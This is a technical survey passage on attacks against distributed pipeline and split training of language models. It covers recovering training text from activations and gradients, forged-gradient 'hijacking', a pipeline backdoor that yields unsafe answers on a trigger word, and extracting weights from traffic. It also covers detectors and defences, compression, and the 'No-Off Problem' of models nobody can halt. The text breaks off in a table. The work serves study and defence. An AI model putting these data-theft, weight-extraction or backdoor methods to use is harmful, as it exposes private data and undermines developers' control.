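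In a run from scratch, the formula for the gradient still holds, but an outsider doesn't know the output vectors. They might still be able to identify some tokens at the start of training. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so the gradient at the last hidden state is close to the average output vector minus the true token's vector. All positions followed by the same token then have nearly the same gradient. An observer at a boundary very close to the output could group positions by gradient without knowing any weights, then match the largest groups to the most common tokens. The groups would be harder to separate at earlier boundaries and as the model learned. This attack is untested, and common words would again be the easiest to identify.

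Gradients might also help an attacker keep a copy of the front layers up to date. Site A computes its weight updates from the text, its current weights and the gradients that return across the boundary. An observer who started with the right weights, captured all the traffic, recovered the text and knew the optimiser's settings could in principle repeat each update. Errors in the recovered text would gradually make the copy diverge from the real weights, and no published experiment shows how long it would remain usable.

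## Tampering with backward signals to make earlier layers leak

The gradients that cross a boundary also determine what the front layers learn. The first stage calculates its weight gradient by combining the activation gradient it receives with its own derivatives:

∂L/∂θ_1 = (∂X_1/∂θ_1)ᵀ · G_1

This gives the right update only if G_1 is the derivative of the training loss. If a dishonest later stage sends the derivative of some other function of X_1, the front layers learn to minimise that function instead. The first stage can't easily tell the two derivatives apart because both are arrays of the same shape. The dishonest stage can therefore train the front layers to produce activations that it can already decode.

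Tampering could matter most when a model is trained from scratch. A passive attacker struggles there because it has no copy of the front layers, but a tamperer doesn't need one because it uses forged gradients to choose how those layers encode their input. Tampering doesn't work on front layers that are frozen during fine-tuning, because forged gradients can't change weights that the developer never updates.

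### The feature-space hijacking attack

The best-known attack of this kind comes from Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, and targets split learning. The dishonest server abandons its part of the model, along with the task that the client wanted to train. It trains three networks of its own instead:

- an encoder, which turns an image into an array shaped like the client's activations;
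- a decoder, which turns that array back into the image;
- a discriminator, which tries to distinguish the encoder's arrays from the client's activations.

The server trains the encoder and decoder on public images. It then sends the client gradients that push the client's layers to fool the discriminator. If f(x) is the activation for a private image x, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an array came from the encoder, the client's layers unknowingly minimise

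log(1 − D(f(x)))

As they improve, their activations come to resemble the encoder's arrays, and the server's decoder can turn them into images.

The server needs unlabelled images of the same general kind as the private ones, such as faces if the client is training on faces, but it doesn't need to know the client's weights, architecture or task.

Pasquini and colleagues recovered accurate copies of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing within about 1,000 training steps. Handwritten characters from Omniglot took about 2,000 steps, and celebrity portraits from CelebA about 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly affected the quality of the final copies. Extra layers are a weak defence because the attacker retrains all the layers in front of the boundary.

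The public images did not have to match the private ones closely. Using UTKFace, a more varied collection of faces, to attack CelebA worked almost as well as using other CelebA images. When CelebA was the public set and UTKFace the private one, the attack recovered pictures of infants, which CelebA doesn't contain. The server could also replace the decoder with a classifier to infer a single attribute. The classifier identified the gender of people in the private photographs with over 90% accuracy, in far fewer steps than full reconstruction took.

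One proposed defence has the client penalise any correlation between its inputs and its activations. Pasquini and colleagues overcame it by multiplying the forged loss by 25.

### Detectors and quieter attacks

Pasquini and colleagues expected clients to have trouble noticing the attack. A client can't run the whole model, so it relies on the server to report how training is going. The server can separately train a model for the intended task and report that model's results.

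But the forged objective doesn't depend on the labels, and *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) exploits this to detect the attack. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. Because these labels contradict what the model has learned, an honest server's gradients differ from the usual ones in direction and size, while a hijacker's look the same. SplitGuard caught the attack during the first pass through the data in all 100 runs on each of four image collections. It also caught every run in which the server averaged its forged objective with the honest one.

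*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) then introduced SplitSpy, an attack that SplitGuard could not distinguish from honest training. SplitSpy also trains an honest model alongside the attack and uses it to look for examples whose labels seem wrong. It returns honest gradients for those examples and forged ones for the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its reconstructions scored about 0.66 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The original attack did about as well with no detector running, but scored 0.09 with SplitGuard running.

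Fu and colleagues also proposed a detector that compares the gradients received during normal training, so there are no test batches for the server to detect. In an honest classifier, two examples with the same label usually produce more similar gradients than two with different labels, while a hijacker's gradients show no such difference. The detector caught both the original attack and SplitSpy, as well as four variants designed to make the forged gradients depend on the labels.

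*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general method. The client first trains the entire network alone on about 1% of its data and records the gradients. During the real run, it raises an alarm if most of the recent gradients from the server are outliers compared with that record. SplitOut caught every run of the original attack, of SplitSpy and of a backdoor attack. It also caught at least 98% of runs in which the server averaged forged and honest objectives.

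SplitGuard and SplitOut both caught every run of the original attack, but they differ in false alarms and speed. SplitGuard's results depend on how long the client waits before deciding.

| Detector | Share of first pass completed at detection | False alarms: digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, using only the latest score | 2–12% | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
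| SplitGuard, using a majority of averaged scores | 55–70% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| SplitOut | About 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |

When SplitGuard detected the attack quickly, the attacker had recovered little more than noise. Waiting for a majority gave the attacker time to produce better images, although those from the two CIFAR datasets still lacked the originals' distinguishing features.

The detectors have outperformed the attacks so far, but mainly when the attacks begin at the start of training. An attack that starts later could be harder to catch. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that honest gradients also change during training, so a detector calibrated at the start might mistake later honest gradients for an attack. Liu and colleagues describe another stealthy attack, SIA, which continues to train the client's layers on the real task while hijacking them.

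### Would it work in a training pipeline?

Nobody seems to have tried feature-space hijacking on a language model. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mark the attacks designed for or tested on language models, and they mark none of the hijacking attacks. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a party anywhere in a chain of stages could carry out the attack. That party would discard the gradient it received and send back a forged one, and the honest stages before it would carry the effect back to the first layer.

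To do this, the attacker must run a stage or be able to alter messages on a link without authentication.

The developer of a pipeline can also see more than a split-learning client can. An honest last stage measures the real loss, so the attacker can't report false progress. Front layers trained to suit the attacker's decoder stop learning to help with prediction, so the loss should get worse.

It is unclear how much a hijack would harm the model. Hijacked activations still contain the text, so the later layers could learn to predict from them, and the model might behave like a slightly shallower one. Erdoğan and colleagues found something similar when testing SplitGuard. They trained a simple classifier on the client's activations, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 28.3% accuracy after honest training and 28.9% when the server had trained on random labels. A sudden hijack late in a run would probably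 cause a visible jump in the loss, but one that began at the first step might look like the result of poorly chosen settings, especially if the developer had no earlier run to compare it with. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* (2026) reports that an attacker running one of four stages made a one-billion-parameter Llama model give unsafe answers to 94% of prompts containing a trigger word, without noticeably harming its performance on the training task.

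Copies of the front stage provide some protection, because they average their weight gradients. With about 15 machines per stage, as in Pluralis-8B, one dishonest machine would supply roughly 7% of the gradients. SplitGuard's experiments give a rough idea of how this dilution affects an attack. The attacker's images looked random when the forged objective had a weight of 1%, but at 50% they were hard to distinguish from those of a full attack. Nobody has tested a share near 7%. An attacker could also try to compensate by sending larger gradients, although these would be easier to spot. Averaging helps less when copies synchronise rarely. A copy that trains alone for 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, could drift a long way if most of its gradients came from one dishonest machine.

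The split-learning detectors would need adapting. A developer could scramble the next-token labels in a few microbatches and check how the returning gradients change, as SplitGuard does. But SplitGuard gave the most false alarms on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and where the model reached only about 36% accuracy after three passes. A language model has far more possible labels, many of them hard to predict. SplitOut requires the client to train the whole network briefly, which is impractical when the model is too large for one site. A developer with its own machines in every stage could instead use the gradients from those machines as the honest reference.

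### Checking the signals between stages

Research on tampering in pipelines has mostly concerned sabotage. In *Position*, a paper calling for more work on the subject, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume that the first and last stages are trustworthy but that any stage in between may not be. They distinguish attackers who quietly infer private data from attackers who alter activations or gradients to ruin the model. They kept a language model from converging, even after many training steps, by flipping signs and adding noise.

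Lu and colleagues explain why defences for data-parallel training don't transfer directly to a single pipeline. When several machines compute gradients for the same weights, a server can compare them and reject the outliers. In a single pipeline, each stage receives only one version of its input and has nothing to compare it with. They propose a check on each stage, which they say is certain to detect this kind of sabotage within the same training step. They then skip the malicious stage rather than restart the run.

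When several copies of the pipeline run, their activations and gradients can be compared. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Pluralis that does this with trusted machines placed between the stages. These verifiers keep a running average of the activations and gradients from each stage and measure how far each new array is from it. They ban a machine immediately for an extreme deviation, or after five milder ones. The system assumes that fewer than half of the machines in any stage are malicious and that the run begins with an honest period, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests.

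The main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter Llama-style model from scratch for 5,000 steps on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. SENTINEL detected at least 92% of the attackers who altered activations, and usually all of them. Its detection rate varied much more for attackers who altered gradients.

| Change to the gradients | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
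|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Random values | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Subtle noise | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Every sign reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| About 10% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.982 | 3.994 |

SENTINEL detected every attacker who reversed the signs of activations but none who did the same to gradients. This is probably because gradients average out to nearly zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the average as an unaltered one.

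Dolatabadi and colleagues note that the attacks SENTINEL missed did little harm to training, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, undetected tampering can shift the final model only by a limited amount. These results are reassuring about sabotage but much less so about leaks, because a hijacker wants to change the direction of the gradients while damaging the loss as little as possible. Reversing every sign changes that direction about as much as possible. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test any attack designed to extract data, so how well SENTINEL would detect one is unknown.

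Its performance also varied with the mix of attacks and the size of the model. When 37.5% of the machines were malicious and used a mix of attacks, it caught 87 to 92% of them, and the final loss stayed within about 0.01 of that in a run without attackers. On a four-billion-parameter model with 176 machines, it caught 69% of the machines that altered activations, and the loss was 0.05 higher than without attackers. It caught every attacker who knew how the running average worked and used that knowledge to build false signals.

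The verifiers can be added to the trainers that already relay messages in systems such as Pluralis-8B. Verifiers must read the activations and gradients of every machine they check. An intruder who took over a verifier could collect all that traffic and alter it after the check.

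## What the traffic reveals about the model's weights

Pipeline stages send each other activations and backward signals computed with the weights, but not the weights themselves. Someone who wants the model must infer the weights from this traffic, or join the training run and take them one stage at a time.

### What the shape and timing of messages show

The dimensions of a readable activation array, B × T × d, give the number of sequences in a microbatch, the sequence length and the hidden width. The direction activations travel shows the order of the stages. An observer who knows the hardware could also estimate how many layers a stage has by timing how long it holds each microbatch.

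Encryption hides the values in each message but usually not its length. One 8,192-token sequence in Llama 3 405B produces a message of about 268 megabytes at two bytes per value. A sequence twice as long in a model half as wide would produce a message of the same length, so an eavesdropper learns the product of sequence length and model width but has to guess each one. If the developer hasn't published the architecture, message lengths would reveal the model's approximate size.

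### Imitating a stage from its inputs and outputs

An observer who can read the links on both sides of stage i sees each activation that enters and each one that leaves. They can train a network h of their own to turn one into the other, by minimising

‖h(X_{i−1}) − X_i‖²

If three sites divided Llama 3 405B equally, the middle stage would have about 135 billion weights. In one step of the earlier example, it sends the next stage about 2.7 × 10¹¹ values, twice the number of weights, all computed with the same weights. The traffic may well contain enough information to determine what the stage does to ordinary text, but this count doesn't show that anyone could train h to match the stage.

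A perfect imitation of the model may still have different weights, such as one of the N! equivalent arrangements that Gupta and Raskar counted. An imperfect imitation may match the original on common text but fail on rare inputs. A close imitation is enough for someone who only wants free use of the model.

Research on shrinking language models gives a rough idea of how well this could work, because it trains replacement layers on the same kind of data. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaced consecutive layers of Llama2-7B, about a quarter of its weights, with a small feed-forward network. The network started from random weights and learned only from the activations entering and leaving the original layers on 30,000 text samples.

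| Test | Original model | Layers removed | Layers imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 classification tests | 49.2 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 19.4 | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 60.2 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 16.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The model kept 93% of its classification performance with the imitation in place of the original layers, but it kept 89% with those layers removed. The layers were also easy to imitate, having been chosen because they changed the activations least. The imitation was almost useless on maths. But an attacker would have no reason to use such a small replacement and could copy the stage's full architecture.

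At a larger scale, *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) trained more efficient versions of each of the 80 layers in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to reproduce the original layer's output. Each version was trained separately, on about a billion tokens. A 51-billion-weight model assembled from these pieces scored 78.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 81.7 for the original. Errors built up because each piece was trained on the original's activations but, once assembled, received slightly wrong outputs from the piece before it. Anyone who imitated several stages separately would have the same problem. The result also overstates how well an attacker would do, because many of the pieces began with weights derived from the original's.

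### What the backward signals add

Activation gradients show how a stage responds to small changes in its input. By the chain rule,

G_{i−1} = J_iᵀ G_i

where J_i is the Jacobian of the whole stage. An observer on both sides sees G_i arrive and G_{i−1} leave, so a faithful imitation must have a Jacobian that turns one into the other.

For a stage that only multiplies by a matrix, y = Wx, the Jacobian is W. Suppose the rows of W are (2, 1) and (0, 3). If the gradient (1, 0) arrives, the stage sends back the first row, (2, 1), and if (0, 1) arrives, it sends back the second, (0, 3). Real gradients usually produce a mix of the rows, but an observer could still solve for W after seeing as many linearly independent gradients as W has rows, along with what the stage sends back for each.

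A transformer stage is nonlinear, so its Jacobian changes with every input. For one 8,192-token sequence in Llama 3 405B, the Jacobian has about 134 million rows and as many columns, and the traffic reveals a single weighted sum of the rows. This is far too little to determine the Jacobian, but it doubles the number of values that an imitation has to match. The observer can add them to the training objective, with λ setting their importance:

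‖h(X_{i−1}) − X_i‖² + λ‖J_hᵀ G_i − G_{i−1}‖²

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested a similar objective on image classifiers in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They imagined a company that explains its model's decisions by showing customers the gradient of the output with respect to their input. A copy of a small handwritten-digit classifier needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy with those gradients and 1,000 without them. For the deeper networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, the gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

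Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can exactly reproduce the function of a two-layer ReLU network with h hidden units, with on the order of h log h queries. The gradient of such a network is constant within each region of the input space and jumps where a hidden unit switches on or off. A binary search finds each jump. The jump's size and direction give one unit's weights up to a sign, and the network's outputs determine the signs. They left open whether the proof extends to three layers.

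The method transfers poorly to a pipeline. It needs inputs chosen by the attacker, but a passive observer can't choose the text the developer trains on. It also relies on sharp jumps, which the smooth activation functions in most large language models don't have.

### Working from a single boundary

With only two sites, an outsider can't observe both the input and the output of a stage. *UnSplit* attacks the client's front layers using only their output. The server starts with a random input and random weights for those layers. It then alternates between adjusting the input and adjusting the weights, holding the other fixed, until the result matches the recorded activation.

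Erdoğan and colleagues cloned a client's layers. With one layer in front of the boundary, the clone classified 97.5% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98% for the client's own layers, and 58% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 71%. With six layers, the clone's accuracy fell to 63% on digits and 19% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. A front stage with dozens of transformer layers would be far harder to clone.

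The layers after the boundary are exposed differently, through the activation gradients sent back across it. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) studied a dishonest client that has the front layers and tries to copy the server's layers. The client receives these gradients but never sees a prediction. The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copies.

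| Attack | Fine-tuning: 2 hidden layers | 5 layers | 8 layers | From scratch: 2 hidden layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use gradients to craft training images | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 86.0% | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Train a copy to return the same gradients | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% | 53.1% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Train the missing layers on real data, without gradients | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 78.6% |
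| Train a whole network on the same data | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The attacks in the first two rows used up to 100,000 gradient queries. They worked well when only two layers were hidden and the server's weights hardly changed, as in fine-tuning. In training from scratch, the same query returned very different gradients at different times, because the server's layers kept changing. The attacker waited until the last fifth of the run, when the weights had begun to change more slowly, and still did much worse.

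The third attack did not use the gradients, but it mostly outperformed the attacks that did. The attacker had a copy of the front layers and some of the real training images (1,000 for fine-tuning and 5,000 for training from scratch). Because the front layers already extracted useful features, the attacker only had to train new layers on top of them. Someone who had recorded a language model's activations and recovered the text could do the same by training new later layers to predict the next token. They would not have to train the front layers, but they would need those layers, or an imitation, to run the resulting model on new text.

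### From small networks to a transformer stage

The networks in these experiments are tiny. The middle stage in the three-site example is about 12,000 times as large as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The extraction attacks were also less effective on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the copy Li and colleagues extracted was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the original, even with only two hidden layers.

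Someone watching a large run would have enough data. Bercovich and colleagues used a billion tokens to imitate their layers, and that many would pass through the example pipeline in 60 steps. Storing the activations from both sides of a stage for those tokens would take about 66 terabytes. The final steps would be the best ones to record, because the weights are then closest to those of the finished model.

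Nobody seems to have measured how many tokens it takes to learn to imitate a full-sized transformer stage, starting from random weights. The number could be a small fraction of the original training data, since every token comes with thousands of target values. It could also be so large that training a model independently would be easier.

A good imitation of the front layers could also serve as the copy that the best inversion attacks need. An attacker could train the imitation on text they recognised, then use it to recover the rest. But SipIt works only if the copy's error is small, and building a copy that accurate is probably harder than building one that predicts text well.

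### Making stolen stages incompatible

A participant already holds the weights of its own stage, so it needs none of these methods to get them. It can get the other stages' weights by leaving and rejoining under new names until it has held every stage. Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines in a run with ten stages and ten copies of each, and the system assigns machines at random. The attacker will almost certainly have held every stage after 1,000 rounds of assignment, according to Long and colleagues' formula.

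*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposed paying contributors with a share in the model. That share would lose its value if anyone could extract the weights from the traffic.

*Unextractable Protocol Models*, which Pluralis published in May 2026, tries to prevent this with the changing random matrices mentioned earlier, which make weights from different times incompatible. Long and colleagues write activations as rows. Stage i finishes by multiplying them by a matrix V_i, and the next stage begins by multiplying the result by U_{i+1}. At regular intervals, the two stages pick a random invertible matrix T and change their weights:

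V_i → V_i T

U_{i+1} → T⁻¹ U_{i+1}

The changes cancel because V_i T T⁻¹ U_{i+1} = V_i U_{i+1}, so the model as a whole behaves as before and only the activations between the two stages differ.

Suppose T has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which rotates a pair of numbers by 90 degrees. If stage i used to send (2, 1), it now sends (−1, 2), and the next stage's new weights undo the rotation. An attacker who joins the old version of stage i to the new version of stage i + 1 feeds (2, 1) into the new weights. These undo a rotation that was never applied, so stage i + 1 computes its output as if the original activation had been (1, −2), and the output is wrong.

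Each new transform multiplies the earlier ones. To join stage i from time t to stage i + 1 from a later time t′, the attacker needs the product of all the transforms in between, which the paper calls the bridge matrix:

T̂ = T_i(t+1) · … · T_i(t′)

Participants know the latest transform, so they could bridge a gap of one interval. Newcomers therefore have to wait two intervals before taking part. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker now has to hold every stage within three consecutive intervals. In the example above, the chance of that over 1,000 intervals is less than one in a trillion.

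The method restricts how developers can build and train the model. The usual normalisation steps don't work with transformed activations, so each needs an extra matrix. The common optimiser Adam doesn't work either, because it stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to transform them. Long and colleagues used Muon instead.

### Finding the missing transform

The activations themselves can give the bridge away. If the same input passes through the model at both times and the weights have changed only through the transforms, then

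X_i(t′) = X_i(t) T̂

The attacker has recorded both sets of activations, so T̂ is the only unknown. In the example, suppose one token's activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another's from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The first token gives the top row of T̂, (0, 1). Subtracting twice the first token's new activation from the second's gives the bottom row, (−1, 2) − 2 · (0, 1) = (−1, 0). In general, the attacker needs d tokens with linearly independent activations, where d is 2,048 for Llama 3.2 1B.

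Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would make extraction easy, but consider it impractical. Training data are vast and reach the pipelines in random order, so the same input is unlikely to reach the attacker twice. Even if it did, the weights would have changed in between. An attacker who also controlled an earlier stage both times could send the same made-up activations, but the other participants could compare these with normal traffic and expel the sender.

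The reply is more convincing for training than for a finished model in use. An attacker who is also a customer, like the one Luo and colleagues studied, could submit the same few pages of text at both times, and the requests would not look unusual. A finished model's weights change only through the transforms, so the equation would hold almost exactly.

An attacker may not need matching inputs. The transforms that work best in training are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect the activations without changing any length or angle. Two large samples of ordinary traffic should therefore form nearly the same cloud of points in different orientations. An attacker could try to line up the clouds by the directions in which they are widest, much as vec2vec does with embeddings. This is untested, and directions in which the cloud is equally wide would be hard to tell apart.

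The scheme also depends on secure communication between machines, which Long and colleagues assume. Stage i creates each transform and sends it to stage i + 1, so an eavesdropper who read every message could multiply the transforms to get any bridge. A participant who stayed at one boundary throughout would also see every transform there.

### How much a mismatched set of weights is worth

An attacker who can't find the bridges can still join the mismatched stages and train the result. Long and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 1B, using different transforms at the boundaries between its layers. The stitched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Bringing it down to 20, close to the original model's 19, took at least 60% of the computation needed to get there from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80%.

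These figures probably overstate the protection. The experiment treated every layer as a separate stage, whereas Pluralis-8B had seven stages, so an attacker would have only six boundaries to repair. An attacker could also freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing bridges, which have about 4 million values each in a model of this width. Long and colleagues don't report trying that.

The result also does not meet Long's earlier definition, which requires that extracting a usable model take more computation than training one from scratch. The 2026 paper uses a weaker standard, arguing that most attackers probably could not manage even a tenth of the original computation. That is plausible for a very large model, but not for the one-billion-parameter model in the test.

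Applying an orthogonal transform every 100 training steps increased running time by 1.6% and memory use by less than 1%. GPT-2 models of three sizes reached almost the same loss with the transforms as without them. All the experiments were simulations on a single machine, so they don't show how well the method works over slow links, or whether timing and other side channels leak information. The security analysis also assumes that most participants are honest.

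Long and colleagues warn that, if the method works, nobody could inspect or disable the model's weights, which would rule out some safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. Long had earlier named part of this the "No-Off Problem", in which no single party can halt a model that many people run together. Long nevertheless argued that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk because it is more transparent than development inside a few companies. Hidden weights weaken that argument, even if the code and data are public. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results, but those participants would also earn money from keeping it running.

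## How compression for slow links changes the exposure

The attacks described so far mostly use full activations. Runs over home internet connections send compressed activations instead, often only a hundredth of the size, which might leave an attacker too little information to reconstruct the text. But two of the three main compression methods require the receiving stage to have the tokens it is processing, so an attacker who controls that stage could read the text directly.

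### Why activations are hard to compress

When data-parallel copies of a model average their weight gradients, their compression errors tend to cancel each other. A copy can also save whatever the compressor left out and add it to its next gradient, a technique called error feedback.

Neither remedy works in a pipeline. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, point out that a compressed activation is the direct input to the next stage, so any error passes through the later layers and distorts the gradients that come back. There is no second version of the activation to average with the first, and a later message can't correct the error because the next microbatch contains different text.

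In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove that these errors can grow exponentially with depth if the weights and activations are large enough. If each stage made an error 50% larger, for example, an error from the first boundary would be about 11 times as large six stages later. They also trained an eight-layer model with three standard compression methods: keeping only the largest values, approximating the array with a smaller one, and rounding. The first two failed to converge at 100-fold compression. Rounding also failed, even though it can compress 16-bit values at most 16-fold, because each value needs at least one bit.

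### Why Subspace Networks need the tokens

Ramasinghe and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, changed the model so that there would be less to send. The activation at a boundary is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added. Subspace Networks restrict certain weight matrices so that all these additions lie in one k-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space. A d × k matrix, U_k, describes the subspace. Its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If X̂ is the sum of the additions, then

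X̂ = X̂ U_k U_kᵀ

The sender can therefore transmit X̂U_k, which has k numbers per token, and the receiver can multiply it by U_kᵀ to recover X̂ exactly. With d = 4,096 and k = 40, this compresses the activations about 100-fold. The gradients return in the same compressed form.

The embeddings don't fit this scheme, because confining them to the subspace made the model worse. Ramasinghe and colleagues instead gave each token a fixed embedding, which can point in any direction, and a trainable part inside the subspace. Every stage stores the table of fixed embeddings, T_fixed, from the start of training. The sender subtracts the fixed embeddings and the position embeddings, PE, and the receiver adds them back:

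X_compressed = (X − PE − T_fixed[t]) U_k

X = X_compressed U_kᵀ + PE + T_fixed[t]

Here t is the list of token indices, the numbers that identify each token in the vocabulary.

Suppose d is 2, k is 1, U_k is (0.6, 0.8) and there are no position embeddings. The activation is (4, 2), and its token, "cat", has the fixed embedding (1, −2). The sender subtracts the embedding to get (3, 4), which is 5 times (0.6, 0.8), and sends the number 5. The receiver multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 to get (3, 4), then adds (1, −2) to get (4, 2). If it added the fixed embedding of "dog", (−1, 1), it would get (2, 5) instead.

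Anyone running a participating stage can therefore read the text by looking up the tokens in the vocabulary, without an inversion attack. A company that kept the first and last stages on its own premises would still have to send the text to the rented machines in the middle. It could replace the token indices with secret numbers, but this would be a simple substitution cipher, which an attacker could probably break by counting how often each number appeared.

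For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues used a newer version of the method that writes each restricted weight matrix as ZU_kᵀ and trains only Z. This saves memory and automatically keeps the additions inside the subspace. The sender still subtracts the fixed embeddings and the receiver still adds them back, so this version must need the token indices too.

The indices probably reached the stages through the trainers, which loaded the text and relayed every activation. Pluralis' *Research Foundations* states that only the compressed values cross the network between stages, which can be true only if the indices take another route. Sending the fixed embeddings instead would require 5,120 numbers per token, which would undo the savings from compression and identify the tokens anyway. Sending the indices adds little traffic, since a token index takes 17 bits, while Pluralis-8B compressed each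 activation to about 51 values, or 1,632 bits at four bytes per value. In Pluralis-13B, whose machines pass microbatches directly to one another, the indices may travel with the activations.

Knowing the tokens also helps an attacker who wants the weights. A participant receives both the text and the activations that the front layers computed from it, the data it would need to train an imitation of those layers. Compression could also weaken the random transforms that Long and colleagues proposed to make stolen stages incompatible. If the stages applied those transforms to 40 compressed values, each bridge matrix would have 1,600 entries instead of about 4 million, and an attacker could solve for it with 40 suitable pairs of matching activations.

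### Two newer methods

*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need the token indices. A small neural network, the encoder, sits at the end of each stage and reduces the activation from 4,096 values to 40 or 32. A decoder at the start of the next stage expands it again. Both are trained with the rest of the model, and only the compressed values cross the boundary.

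A two-billion-parameter model with 128-fold compression reached a perplexity of 21.77 after 26 billion tokens, compared with 21.75 for an uncompressed model. The comparison somewhat favours ResBM because the compressed model was trained with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW. In the same study, uncompressed models learned faster with Muon than with AdamW.

Janson and colleagues kept the token indices but learned a separate subspace for each boundary, which changes at every training step. Each stage also has its own trainable table of token embeddings to subtract or add back. Their algorithm sends the token indices in the same message as the compressed activation, so an eavesdropper who could read that message would get the text immediately.

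| Method | Values sent per token | Full width | Does the receiving stage need the token indices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Networks | 40 | 4,096 | Yes |
| Subspace Networks in Pluralis-8B | About 51 | 5,120 | Yes |
| ResBM | 32 or 40 | 4,096 | No |
| Learned subspaces (one-billion-parameter model) | 256 | 2,048 | Yes, and the sender includes them |

The studies disagree about how well Subspace Networks work. Ramasinghe and colleagues reported slightly better perplexity with compression than without it, 12.53 against 12.61 for a 640-million-parameter model. Janson and colleagues found that Subspace Networks raised the loss by 8 to 15%, even when compressing activations only four- to eight-fold, while their own method raised it by at most about 2%. Aboudib and colleagues found that ResBM outperformed Subspace Networks, although they had to write their own implementation of the latter because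 no official code was available. Developers who choose ResBM for its performance will also stop sending the text to every stage.

### Whether smaller messages hide the text

Without the token indices, an attacker has to recover the text from the compressed values. ResBM's smallest message has 32 values per token, or 512 bits at two bytes per value, which is 30 times the size of a token index. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91% of tokens from expert choices that carried at most 206 bits per token. A ResBM activation is therefore large enough to hold the information that identifies its token, but its size doesn't show that the compressed values keep that information.

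There is reason to expect the compressed values to reveal many of the tokens. In ResBM, the later layers get no other information about the text, so training pushes the encoder to keep whatever they need to make predictions. In Subspace Networks, the compressed values include the trainable part of each token's embedding, so an eavesdropper who captured these values but not the indices would still have a direct clue to each token.

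Janson and colleagues also measured the similarity between different tokens' activations before and after compression, and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of similarities. Inversion attacks rely on these similarities when they group activations or look for the closest match, so they may work almost as well on compressed activations.

Nobody appears to have tested an inversion attack on any of the three methods. The simplest test would be to run SipIt on a ResBM model and compare the 32 compressed values instead of the full activation. The encoder would count as part of the front layers, so an attacker without a copy of it would face the same problem as with any other unknown layer.

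Compression may hide more of the backward signal, which an attacker reads by comparing it with every token's output vector. Random vectors resemble one another more when they have fewer dimensions. Among 128,256 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the closest match to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.07. With 40 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.6, so the right token would stand out much less. The backward signal could still narrow the choice to a short list, which is how Politis and Pappas used it in their joint attack.

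Smaller messages are also easier to record. Without compression, the activations crossing one boundary in Pluralis-8B would have taken about 10,000 terabytes over the whole run. Compressed to 51 values per token, they took about 100 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. An observer could keep all of them and decide later which documents to attack.

### Training with rounded signals

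Politis and Pappas also tested a simpler compression method, rounding the signals during training. A server trained two, four or six consecutive layers of GPT-2, starting at one of the first four layers, and the client ran the rest. Each run fine-tuned the model for 128 steps on 32-token passages. One set of runs rounded activations and gradients to eight bits. The other set rounded both to four bits, clipped the gradients and added noise to them.

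The attacker used only the simple linear map described earlier, again fitted on 32 public passages. The table shows the runs in which the server trained four layers, averaged over eight repetitions. Recovery is in percentage points above the result of always guessing the most common token. Extra loss is relative to a model that the client trained alone.

| Server's first layer (counting from 0) | Layers before the observed boundary | Recovery, 8-bit | Extra loss, 8-bit | Recovery, 4-bit with noise | Extra loss, 4-bit with noise |
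|---|---|---|---|---|---|
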